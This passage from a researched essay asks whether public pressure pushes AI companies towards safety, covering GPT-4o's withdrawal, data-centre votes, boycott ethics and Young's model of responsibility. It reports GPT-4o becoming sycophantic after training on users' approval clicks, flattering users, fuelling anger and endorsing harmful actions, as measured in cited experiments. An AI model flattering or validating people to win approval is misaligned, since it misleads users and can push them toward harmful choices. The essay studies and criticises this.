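- The company can satisfy the less demanding critics cheaply, as Facebook tried to do with new privacy settings.

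It should be expected to persist when:

- People can switch once and then carry on as before, as many of Claude's new users seem to have done.
- The grievance is local and keeps returning. Opponents of data centres were winning votes in Wisconsin in April 2026 and in ten states in November.
- Organisers can pay for what their supporters have given up, as they did in Montgomery.
- Somebody has a legal power that works without public attention, like the 2012 order against Facebook or the Illinois right to sue.
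- A scheduled event brings the issue back, as United Nations conferences have done for climate change.

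## Does public pressure push AI companies towards safety?

Even lasting public pressure can push AI companies away from safety, because people do not always ask for it. In 2025, ChatGPT users pushed OpenAI both towards safety and away from it over a single model, GPT-4o.

### How users' approval made GPT-4o flatter them

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores their answers on several measures called reward signals. In a spring 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this and other changes probably weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery. The update reached all users on 25 April and made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. It also fuelled their anger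 and encouraged them to act impulsively.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the updated GPT‑4o felt slightly off, but the company launched it because a small group of users had tried it and liked it. After a public backlash, OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* called the update "overly flattering or agreeable" and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company also promised to start testing for sycophancy, and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when trial users liked it.

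Users had rewarded flattery in individual answers, and OpenAI used their approval directly to train the model. They objected once the flattery became obvious, but OpenAI received those objections only after the launch. The company was also watching its own data that weekend, so outside criticism may not have been the only reason for the withdrawal.

In August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman wrote "ok, we hear you all on 4o" and restored the model for paying users, though without the flattering April update. The loss of GPT-4o's warmth was one cause of the backlash. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) identifies another, the software that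 now chose a model for each request.

Later that month, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's conversations with GPT-4o. OpenAI therefore faced pressure from some users to keep the model and from a bereaved family to take responsibility for it.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and that their feedback had shaped the personality of its newer models, which let people choose a friendlier or warmer style. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put the number at about 100,000, assuming 100 million daily users. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users that month, so the true number may have been several times higher. Only paying users had got the model back, so up to 2% of subscribers could have been choosing it each day.

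These users were asking OpenAI to undo a safety measure. They disliked GPT-5.2 partly because of its safeguards, which the company had added to detect possible health problems and discourage the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

Their campaign has continued, and in October a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights, as the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). After that, OpenAI would no longer be able to withdraw the model or add safeguards to every copy. Outside developers can still build on GPT-4o, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that they will lose access in January 2027. So far the campaign has won six more months of GPT-4o and a lasting change in the tone of its successors.

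### Do people really prefer flattery?

The experiments Clark summarised in his newsletter suggest that the preference extends well beyond GPT-4o's admirers. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each of 11 models endorsed what a person had done or planned to do. The models responded to 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions.

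They reported that the models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. The extended version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* gives 49%. Both figures seem to be differences in percentage points. In the requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the models' rate was 48 points higher. The models sided with 51% of the Reddit writers, where the human figure was zero by design, and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

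The rates for advice and harmful actions are based only on answers that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For advice, the median model gave 885 of these, under a third of the total. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included the other answers. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced the models they tested.

In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the other half. Compared with people who used the disapproving version, those who used the flattering one were 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13%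 more likely to say they would use it again.

The experiment compared flattery with disapproval, so it can't show that people prefer flattery to balanced advice. A chatbot that said both sides had a point might have scored just as well. The experiment had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. A rating after one conversation also reveals little about what someone would want after months of bad advice.

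Participants called the flattering chatbot objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. This suggests that good advice is a credence good, meaning that people can't easily judge its quality even after receiving it, and it explains why users rewarded GPT-4o's flattery until it became obvious. Cheng and colleagues doubt that market forces alone will solve the problem, and suggest that regulators require tests for sycophancy before release. They also think people's preferences might change if they could see when a chatbot was flattering them.

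Political pressure might favour safety more than consumer pressure does, because people want different things from AI regulation than from chatbots. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Someone who wants such rules can still give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that takes their side in a quarrel.

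### Leicht's case for settling safety rules quietly

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *Seductive Salience* that political attention has its own problems. He thinks that once AI is a prominent issue, AI policy depends more on the general political mood than on what AI is doing.

AI affects people through long, complicated chains of causes, so few voters can tell what it has done. If unemployment rises for any reason, many will blame AI. Politicians then fit AI into a message they already have. Bernie Sanders uses it as an example of corporate power, and Josh Hawley uses it as an example of the power of big technology companies. So support for AI rules will rise and fall with the economy and with those politicians' popularity, even if the danger stays the same.

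This matters most for rules that have to be exact, because a roughly right version can be worse than none. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Leicht gave the example of a government imposing so many conditions on models sold to the public that companies keep their best models for their own use. The scenarios he finds most frightening involve those internal models, which thieves could steal or developers could lose control of.

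Leicht accepts that some policies, such as large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs, would never pass without public attention. Attention also works well for blocking policies. Musicians in Nashville and people who fear extinction could all oppose pre-emption without agreeing on what should replace it, but they would find it much harder to write a safety law together.

For frontier safety, he recommends that companies and advocates of regulation compromise before the public takes much notice. They could even coordinate their political spending to encourage candidates to talk about other issues.

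Leicht admits that delaying the public's say on AI troubles him, but he argues that voters elect representatives to attempt solutions during their terms and can then judge the results. He would give officials until at least the next presidential election to try.

That is a reasonable defence of ordinary lawmaking, in which most bills attract little attention but anyone can read them. It is a less convincing defence of paying candidates to avoid a subject, because voters can't judge a record that nobody discusses. And if Barnett is right that some developments in AI are irreversible, voters might respond too late.

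### The case for a mass movement

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues nearly the opposite. For years, people worried about AI safety relied on private meetings among researchers, executives and officials, which did not get them the regulation they wanted. Industry money and populist politicians gained influence in their absence. It argues that the movement needs customers, workers, investors and voters because they have more power over a company than researchers do. John Sherman, who runs a group that campaigns on extinction risk, says "we need to make unsafe AI bad for business".

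Advocates of a mass movement disagree about which issues it should raise. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First expects jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to attract mass support. Extinction risk came last in Trippenbach and colleagues' message tests, so campaigners may need the support of people who care about those other issues to get it on the agenda at all. By contrast, Alfour (2026) argues in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that most people and politicians have never heard of the risk, and that campaigners should tell them about it directly.

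Others argue that people are entitled to a say. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains online creators to explain AI safety, asks how a small group in rich countries could know what would benefit people it never hears from. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends going to town halls, unions and churches and talking to people as equals. This argument does not depend on the public writing better rules than experts would, because people who bear a risk can have a right to help decide about it regardless.

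Leicht replied to an earlier version of this strategy in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Transformer reports that he fears a popular movement would take on everyone's concerns and drop the one that should be central, extinction risk. Some evidence suggests that the public puts its energy into other issues. In February 2026, thousands of messages about GPT-4o flooded the chat of a live podcast with Altman. A month later, a march against the AI race in San Francisco drew at most a couple of hundred people. Both groups wanted to influence the same companies, though typing a message is much easier than marching.

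### Do companies compromise without a threat?

Advocates of mobilisation object that companies will not compromise unless somebody makes refusing worse for them. Leicht partly agrees. He says it is rational for supporters of regulation to seek public attention if the industry opposes every rule, and he warns companies that such opposition would gain them a few months without regulation but lead to much worse regulation later. But he thinks public anger is coming anyway, and that the prospect of it should be enough to make companies negotiate. He also rejects the comparison with tobacco, because AI safety groups are well funded and officials already listen to them.

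Organisers can answer that companies fear future anger only because someone is organising it. The quiet agreements of 2026 support this argument. The bill Anthropic circulated privately was weaker than one already before Congress, and according to Dayen, the voluntary agreement that followed the White House lunch gave the public no role. The industry's super PACs rarely mentioned AI in their advertisements, which suggests they expected to do better when voters were thinking about other issues.

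But a popular movement is a poor bargaining tool, because nobody can promise that millions of angry voters will calm down in return for a concession, the way a senator can drop a bill.

California's experience fits both accounts. In 2024 the governor vetoed a strict safety bill after a public fight between its supporters and the industry. He then appointed a group of experts, and in 2025 he signed the narrower Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Leicht's side can point out that the calmer process produced a law. The other side can answer that the law was weaker, and that companies might not have accepted even that without the earlier fight.

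Leicht's own account of federal policy also shows that officials can be imprecise without public pressure, reacting to the latest shock much as he fears voters would. He told ChinaTalk that the government's AI oversight focuses too much on cyberattacks because officials designed it in alarm at the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. Early access to such a model lets defenders repair their software before attackers can use the model. Early access would help much less against a model that could design new diseases, since nobody could stockpile vaccines for all of them.

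### Do limits on data centres make AI safer?

Opposition to data centres is a useful test of whether public pressure pushes AI companies towards safety, because it wins almost every local vote and is mostly about things other than the safety of AI models.

Public pressure could make AI safer by slowing the growth of computing power, which would give researchers and regulators more time. Suppose the chips available to developers double each year and better algorithms triple what each chip can do, which is the slowest rate Barnett cites. Effective computing power then grows sixfold a year, or 36-fold in two years. If limits on construction cut the growth in chips from 100% to 50% a year, developers reach that 36-fold increase less than five months later. If the limits stop all growth in chips, the delay is about 15 months. It could be longer in practice, because researchers also need chips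 to find better algorithms. Even so, local bans that only slow construction would delay developers only briefly.

Developers can also build data centres abroad. Leicht told ChinaTalk that Australia could quickly host several gigawatts of capacity. He welcomes this from a global point of view, since allied governments would gain some influence over the technology. They could use that influence to demand safety conditions. But developers could choose the country with the most lenient rules, and a future agreement to monitor AI chips would have to cover more countries.

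A national moratorium could try to prevent this. One commenter on *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to another of Leicht's essays, pointed out that Sanders's moratorium bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against AI's dangers, including existential risks. So a populist bill can contain a provision aimed at safety. However, the foreign laws would also have to protect workers and the environment, and hardly any country is likely to qualify. The bill could therefore ban nearly all exports of these chips, and Leicht worries about this kind of imprecision.

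Most limits on data centres do not address model safety. They restrict construction, so companies can keep training models with the chips they have. A company short of chips might postpone its next model, but it might instead cut safety testing or offer less to free users. Outsiders cannot tell which it has done, because companies do not publish how they divide their computing power.

The companies' responses also match what residents asked for. OpenAI's compact after the midterms covered electricity and grid costs, but not how it tests its models. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Leicht, suggested offering every household in a willing town $20,000 a year for ten years. For a town of 5,000 households, that would cost $100 million a year, which a campus earning $2 billion could afford. The payments might please residents very much, but they would not make the models safer.

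The votes may still help indirectly, by convincing politicians that voters will punish them for siding with the AI industry. The votes may have contributed to the three frontier AI bills before Congress in December, though the summer's incidents with AI agents could also explain those bills. If the campaign against data centres has made AI safer so far, it has probably done so by frightening politicians, since it has blocked little computing power.

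### What evidence would decide between the two strategies?

Leicht predicts that public attention makes AI laws more likely to pass but less precise. Advocates of mobilising the public predict that without this attention, laws will fail or favour the industry. Researchers could test both predictions by listing state AI safety bills as legislators introduce them. Experts who did not know how much publicity each bill had received could then judge how well its final text would reduce a specific risk.

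Simply comparing public attention with legislation would still be misleading, because dangerous incidents both attract attention and give legislators good reasons to act. Disputes over data centres could help to separate the two effects. Developers choose sites largely for their power supply, so some states have had bitter arguments about AI mainly because of their electricity grids. Mobilisation would look more useful if those states went on to pass better rules for AI models than similar states without such arguments. If they passed only limits on construction, Leicht's doubts would look justified.

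Companies also hold records of their private lobbying, which would show whether they offered more when a bill was obscure or when it was in the news. OpenAI could find out whether users still prefer a flattering chatbot after several months, or after learning that it flatters them. If they don't, better information might turn consumer pressure towards safety.

Congress may soon provide a partial test. Leicht expects politicians to enter 2027 convinced that they must do something about AI, and the sponsors of the three frontier bills will have to reintroduce them in January. Comparing the December drafts with the versions that emerge from a much more public debate will then show whether the demanding provisions, such as evaluators inside AI companies, were strengthened, made vaguer or dropped.

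## Does one person's choice matter, and are citizens responsible?

QuitGPT's organisers estimated that their campaign had led about 200,000 people to cancel a ChatGPT subscription. If any one of them had kept paying, OpenAI would almost certainly still have amended its Pentagon contract on the same day and in the same words. So the descriptive claim that public reactions affect companies can be true of the public as a whole while seeming false of each person in it. This raises a difficulty for the moral claim that citizens share responsibility for how companies behave, because it is hard to see how people could share responsibility for something that none of them could have changed alone.

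### A small chance of a large effect

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, the philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) thinks that such choices usually do matter. He imagines a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Most purchases change nothing, but a shopper who has no idea how many other people will buy a chicken has a 1 in 25 chance of causing the butcher to order 25 more. The expected effect (the chance of an effect multiplied by its size) is one chicken, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale.

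Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on who buys the 25th chicken. If 67 people each buy one, the butcher orders two crates, and would have ordered two for 66. None of the 67 makes a difference, even the person who buys the 50th, because the next customer would have bought it instead. If exactly 50 people buy one, each of them makes a difference, because any one of them could have prevented the second order by not buying.

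Suppose an AI company moves $50,000 into safety testing for every 1,000 customers who cancel. Someone who cancels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a group of 1,000, so the expected effect of cancelling is to move $50. If 200,000 people cancel, the company moves $10 million, which is also $50 per person.

Kagan argues that a single act can make a difference even when its effect seems too small to notice. He imagines a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each of which adds too little current for the victim to feel. If we ask the victim "are you in pain?" after each switch, the answer is no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change at some switch, and that switch made a difference. The same reasoning applies if a sceptic objects that no executive would ever notice one cancellation, whatever the total. If executives would call an emergency meeting after ten million cancellations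 but not after none, there is some number at which they would start to call one.

### What slack does to the odds

Kagan admits that the argument fails for a shopper who knows the total won't land on a multiple of 25. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, objects that people often know something like this. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers, and sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. If sales to customers went above 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. For one purchase to cause one extra shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the sale that takes him past 18,000, but anyone who knows Richard's sales record knows the chance is far smaller.

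Budolfson thinks real supply chains have similar slack, because shops throw meat away and ranchers mostly raise as many cattle as they can afford to feed. The slack can be small as long as it is reliable.

A large company may also be able to absorb some cancellations without changing what it does. The table compares the company that reacts to every thousandth cancellation with one that makes a single decision: it will put $25 million into safety testing only if 500,000 people cancel, which is again $50 for each person needed. All the numbers are invented. The last three rows assume that the likely totals follow a bell curve, and "give or take" means one standard deviation.

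| When the company reacts | Cancellations expected | Chance that one more is decisive | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every 1,000th | Any number | 1 in 1,000 | $50 |
| Once, at 500,000 | 500,000, give or take 100,000 | 1 in 250,000 | $100 |
| Once, at 500,000 | 200,000, give or take 100,000 | 1 in 23 million | $1.11 |
| Once, at 500,000 | 200,000, give or take 50,000 | 1 in 8 trillion | Almost nothing |

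Joining a boycott is worth more than Kagan's simple sum suggests if the boycott might just succeed, but almost nothing if it will surely fall short. The last two rows differ only in how confident the forecast is, but their answers differ by a factor of more than 300,000. In February 2026, nobody outside OpenAI knew how many cancellations would worry the company or how many there would be, and that uncertainty supports Kagan's argument. By June, when ChatGPT was still growing, it was much easier to see that one more cancellation would not change anything.

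Chappell (2020) points out in *When is inefficacy objectionable* that slack which makes one person's choice ineffective may make the whole group's action ineffective too. If a boycott is certain to fall 300,000 people short of the number it needs, its members achieve nothing together either. The boycott still fails, but this removes some of the paradox, because the individual and the group have the same reason to try something else.

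Cancelling a subscription also differs from not buying a chicken, because ChatGPT's users pay OpenAI directly, without a butcher or wholesaler in between. Cancelling a $20-a-month subscription is therefore certain to reduce the company's revenue by $240 a year, though the loss may not change its decisions. Users' ratings of answers can have an even more direct effect, since a single click can go into the training data without any executive having to notice it. Clicks of this kind taught GPT-4o to flatter users.

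### The chance of casting the deciding vote

The odds that one person's choice matters are easier to estimate for elections, because the threshold for winning is known. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) estimates them for the 2008 presidential election, using state polls from a week before. It multiplies the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for victory by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. The average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, the chance was about 1 in 10 million. *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998) gives the same estimate for a close national election such as 1992.

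Nobody seems to have published such an estimate for a local vote on data centres, but the philosopher Toby Ord has a simple method for finding a minimum. Ord, in *Casting the Decisive Vote*, assumes only that a forecast of the vote share has a single peak. The peak can't be on both sides of 50%, so on one side the likelihood never falls as the result gets closer to a tie. A tie is then at least as likely as the average result on that side. There are about n/2 possible results on each side, where n is the number of voters, and together they have at least the underdog's chance of winning, p. So

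chance of casting the deciding vote ≥ p ÷ (n/2) = 2p/n

The next table applies this to three votes from 2026, assuming that the losing side had a 10% chance of winning before the vote. The vote counts come from Fox Business's *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*, Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) and Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026).

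| Local measure | Result | Votes cast | Minimum chance of deciding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monterey Park, California | 10,321 to 1,362 for a ban | 11,683 | 1 in 58,000 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 2,710 to 1,371 for a public vote on large tax districts | 4,081 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Harwood, North Dakota | 325 to 105 against extra reviews | 430 | 1 in 2,150 |

A voter in Monterey Park therefore had about 1,000 times the chance that an average American had in 2008. Ten per cent may be too high, since the ban won 88% of the official count and the developer had already withdrawn. But if opponents of the ban had only a 1% chance of winning, the voter's chance would still be at least about 1 in 580,000. The opponents' chance would have to be roughly 1 in 10,000 for that minimum to fall to the presidential figure.

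The minimum is useless when everybody knows who will win. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, Gelman (2024) replied to a reader that California's chance of a tied presidential vote is much less than 1 in 20 million, even though fewer than 20 million people were likely to vote there.

Some theorists have got far lower figures for the chance that one vote decides an election by assuming that they know the expected vote share. The philosopher Jason Brennan treated each vote in an election the size of the 2004 US presidential race as a slightly biased coin toss, with a probability such as 50.5%, and found a chance of something like 1 in 10 to the power of 2,659. Ord answers that this model rules out things that have already happened. In 1985, control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, which had almost 2.5 million voters, came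 down to a single vote in one province. The mistake is being too sure of the forecast, which can also make a boycott look more hopeless than it is.

### Does a better chance make a local vote worth more?

In a larger electorate, one vote is less likely to decide the outcome, but the outcome affects more people. If Monterey Park's ban is worth $300 to each of its roughly 60,000 residents, it is worth $18 million in total, and a 1 in 58,000 chance of securing it is worth about $310. If electing the better president would improve AI policy by an amount worth $50 to each of 340 million Americans, the total is $17 billion, and a 1 in 60 million chance of securing that is worth about $280. On these invented values, the national vote is worth nearly as much as the local one.

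Almost all of this benefit goes to other people. The Monterey Park voter's own expected gain is about half a cent, so Olson was right that self-interest gives people little reason to take part. In *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* (2020), the philosopher Zach Barnett argues that voting is rational for someone who counts the benefit to everyone, if the average citizen gains at least twice as much from the better result as the voter gives up by voting, and the chance of deciding the election is not too small.

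The voter could also be wrong about which side is better. Someone who is 60% sure the ban will help, and thinks it would otherwise do equal harm, should value the vote at about $62 instead of $310. The discount could be larger for a national vote on AI, where even specialists disagree about which rules would work.

A vote in a small electorate may still decide little. Harwood's measure would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved large projects. But according to Greenwood, it would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data centre that Applied Digital was already allowed to build there.

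People can do more than cast one vote or cancel one subscription. Someone who brings 100 neighbours to the polls has roughly 100 times one voter's chance of deciding the result. If the 500 people who petitioned the university in Edinburgh succeed, each signature will have cost OpenAI the same amount as eight cancelled subscriptions.

### Young's model of responsibility

A person can owe something even when the expected effect of a single act is tiny. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young explained how in a 2006 article and in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death. The article's main example is sweatshop clothing. Shoppers, shops, brands and factory owners mostly follow the accepted rules, but together they sustain a system in which workers suffer.

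Young contrasted two models of responsibility. Under the liability model, those who caused a past harm by acting wrongly are blamed or fined for it. Courts need this model, and it suits cases such as a company hiding a dangerous fault. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions help to sustain an unjust structure shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it, which people can meet only by acting with others.

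People don't all have the same amount to do. Young gave four considerations, which apply to AI fairly easily:

- Power: someone who buys software for a hospital or a university has more influence over an AI company than a student with a free account.
- Privilege: people who do well out of the present arrangement, such as a consultant whose firm saves thousands of hours with AI, can afford to give up more in order to change it.
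- Interest: people who suffer from the structure have the most to gain from changing it. Young included victims among those responsible, which sounds harsh, but she thought that they often understand best what needs to change.
- Collective ability: members of a union, a church or a shareholders' group can act together without having to build an organisation first.

This view fits what people have achieved so far better than the view that everyone has an equal duty. OpenAI's researchers had power and could organise quickly, and residents of towns with proposed data centres had an interest in the outcome and already knew each other.

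The model rests on the premise that the way companies develop AI is unjust, which many users of AI would reject. One could argue that it is unjust because a few companies impose risks on billions of people who have not agreed to them. Someone who thinks the risks are small and the benefits widely shared would see no unjust structure to change, though they may still have ordinary duties as a voter.

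A stricter view ties responsibility to what each person paid for. In the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, Katz argues that a purchase contributes causally to a company's wrongdoing even when so many people buy that the wrong would have happened anyway. By this argument, a paying subscriber could be complicit in what OpenAI does. The argument would not apply to someone who pays no AI company but votes for a government that lets the companies do as they like, though Young's model could.

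### Does this let companies off?

Companies may welcome the message that citizens are responsible. The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein make the general case in *The i-Frame and the s-Frame* (2022). An i-frame (individual) policy tries to get people to behave better within the existing system, for example by reminding them to save energy, while an s-frame (system) policy changes the rules, for example by taxing carbon. Chater and Loewenstein had both promoted i-frame policies, but came to think that the results were disappointing and that the focus on individuals had drawn support away from larger reforms.

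They also argue that companies encourage the i-frame to avoid regulation. One of their examples is BP, which popularised the idea of a personal carbon footprint while still selling oil. An AI company might similarly tell parents to supervise their children's use of chatbots, or tell users to check every answer, when it could have made the product safer.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry about lost reforms. In 2019 Loewenstein, David Hagmann and Emily Ho found that people were less willing to back a carbon tax when they could also choose a policy that signed households up for green energy by default. The effect shrank when the researchers told people how little the default would achieve. This suggests that a campaign can ask people to cancel subscriptions without weakening support for a law, if it is honest about how little cancelling does.

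Young would reply that responsibility is different from blame. A company that releases a model it knows to be dangerous is to blame, and its customers' responsibility doesn't reduce that blame. Under her model, people are responsible for joining others to change the structure, rather than for becoming perfect consumers. For AI, that usually means working for better laws, regulators and contracts. These are s-frame remedies, and no legislature will supply them until people demand them. The objection is therefore strong against a company that tells customers to fix the problem by shopping carefully, but weak against a campaign for a statute.

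In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum identified a weakness in Young's separation of responsibility from blame. If a person has a duty to act and does nothing for years, it is strange to say that nobody may blame them afterwards. Nussbaum seems right, at least about people with real power, such as a senator who supported AI safety rules in private but never asked for a vote. It is much harder to blame a tired parent who missed a consultation with 52 sub-questions.

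### People with no vote

More than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, and the United States has only about 340 million people. So at least 70% of ChatGPT's users have no vote in the country that regulates OpenAI most directly, and neither do billions of people who have never used it but would suffer from a serious accident. In June 2026 the Commerce Department's letter barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and none of those abroad could vote against the officials who sent it. People in China, the other main home of frontier AI companies, cannot vote their own government out.

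Some foreigners still have influence. They can stop using a product as easily as Americans can, and their governments control access to their markets. Italy used that control to get OpenAI to change ChatGPT in 2023. The Dutch government decides where ASML may export the machines that make the most advanced chips, so Dutch voters arguably have more influence over frontier AI than voters in most American states.

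Most people outside the main AI countries have nothing like that. In 2023 *Time* reported that Kenyan workers had earned less than $2 an hour labelling descriptions of violence and abuse so that OpenAI could make ChatGPT less toxic. On Young's account, they have a strong interest in changing the industry but little power to do it, so they bear less responsibility than an American voter or a large corporate customer. Those with more power would have to act partly on their behalf and could begin by asking them what they want changed.
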